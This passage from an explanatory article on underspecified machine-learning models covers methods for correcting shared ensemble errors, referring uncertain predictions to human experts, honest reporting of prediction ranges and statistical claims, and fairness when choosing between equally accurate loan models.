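The researchers' two other methods target errors that the models may share. Local patching corrects a model when its predictions are mostly too high or too low on similar validation cases. Used alone, it reduced accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues suspect this happened because they compared each case with too few neighbours. Outlier correction flips a training label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. This may repair labelling errors, but it is risky for underdetermined predictions. If every model has learned the background rule, a correctly labelled cow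 in the desert looks like an outlier, and flipping its label removes the evidence that could have shown which rule was right.

### Passing the case to a person

A system can also withhold a prediction. Banerjee and colleagues score each prediction by how far the ensemble's average lies from the decision threshold and how much the models' outputs change when the input changes slightly. They refer low-scoring cases to a human expert.

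On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single model with this rule failed to send about 40% of its errors for review. Ensembles of three missed about 25%, and the full collection of 100 models missed about 15%. Ensembles of ten achieved most of this improvement. The threshold allowed the share of cases sent for review to exceed the error rate by at most 15 percentage points, so with an error rate of about 17%, a person might have to check nearly a third of the cases.

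The remaining errors include cases where the models confidently agree on a wrong answer. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the expert can label every case correctly. An estate agent who knows the local market may be able to price a (2,1) house, but someone who knows only the original two sales can't price it any better than the model.

### Reporting what remains open

Anyone reporting an underdetermined prediction should give the range of answers and say which models that range covers. For the (2,1) house, that could be "$200,000 to $400,000 among linear models that fit both sales and have no negative weights". Reporting the spread across seeds instead could be badly misleading, because that spread was only $710 with small starting weights.

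Claims that one method beats another also need to account for variation between seeds. Earlier work estimated that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, and 53% of those on outlining structures in images, had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better, but it left out this variation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds it in simulations. With a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the simulated chance of a false claim was above 5% for classification studies with fewer than 300 test cases, even when one method led by 6 points.

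Suppose one of two such methods leads by 1 point after a single run of each. If we had no reason to favour either method beforehand, the other still has about a 24% chance of being better on average, even if we measured the lead with unlimited test data. If the average lead were still 1 point after ten runs of each, that chance would be about 1%.

This correction applies to claims about methods. A hospital buying one finished model needs to know how well that model performs, which it can measure on a large test set without any retraining. The hospital also needs separate results for each group of patients.

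### Decisions about people

In the loan example, a lender that uses model A refuses Eve, who would have repaid. The equally accurate model B would have approved her and refused Ana. One view is that the lender may use either model, because it has to use some rule, both make the same number of mistakes, and it can apply whichever it picks to everyone.

Eve can reply that equal accuracy is a reason to use A or B, but not a reason to refuse her in particular. Haghighat and colleagues cite Black, Raghavan and Solon, who called this problem a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022. Her complaint is stronger if every lender uses A, because the same arbitrary choice then denies her a loan everywhere. Picking a model at random for each applicant would spread the refusals but might lower accuracy. In the last column of the reconciliation table, it lowered accuracy by 1% to 4% compared with averaging.

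The case for choosing the less discriminatory model also starts from equal accuracy. Suppose 1,000 applicants would repay, 500 in each of two groups. Model A wrongly refuses 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second, while model B wrongly refuses 50 in each. If the models are equally good at identifying people who won't repay, they are equally accurate. A lender that knows about B then needs some justification other than accuracy for wrongly refusing four times as many people in the first group as in the second.

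It is difficult to decide how hard the lender must search for a model like B. The lender may also choose a model whose gap in refusal rates between groups is small only by chance. With 500 people per group and a 10% refusal rate, the measured gap has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The model with the smallest gap among dozens of candidates may therefore have a larger gap among new applicants, so the lender should check it on fresh data.

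These difficulties limit how the lender should choose, but they don't make accuracy a reason to prefer A. Equal accuracy is better understood as leaving room for other considerations, including discrimination, than as permission to ignore them.

Choosing B still doesn't resolve individual complaints like Eve's. B wrongly refuses at least 30 people in the second group whom A would have approved. Ordinary lending records won't show which model is right in such cases, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The lender could approve some of the applicants on whom the models disagree and record whether they repay, though some loans would go unpaid.
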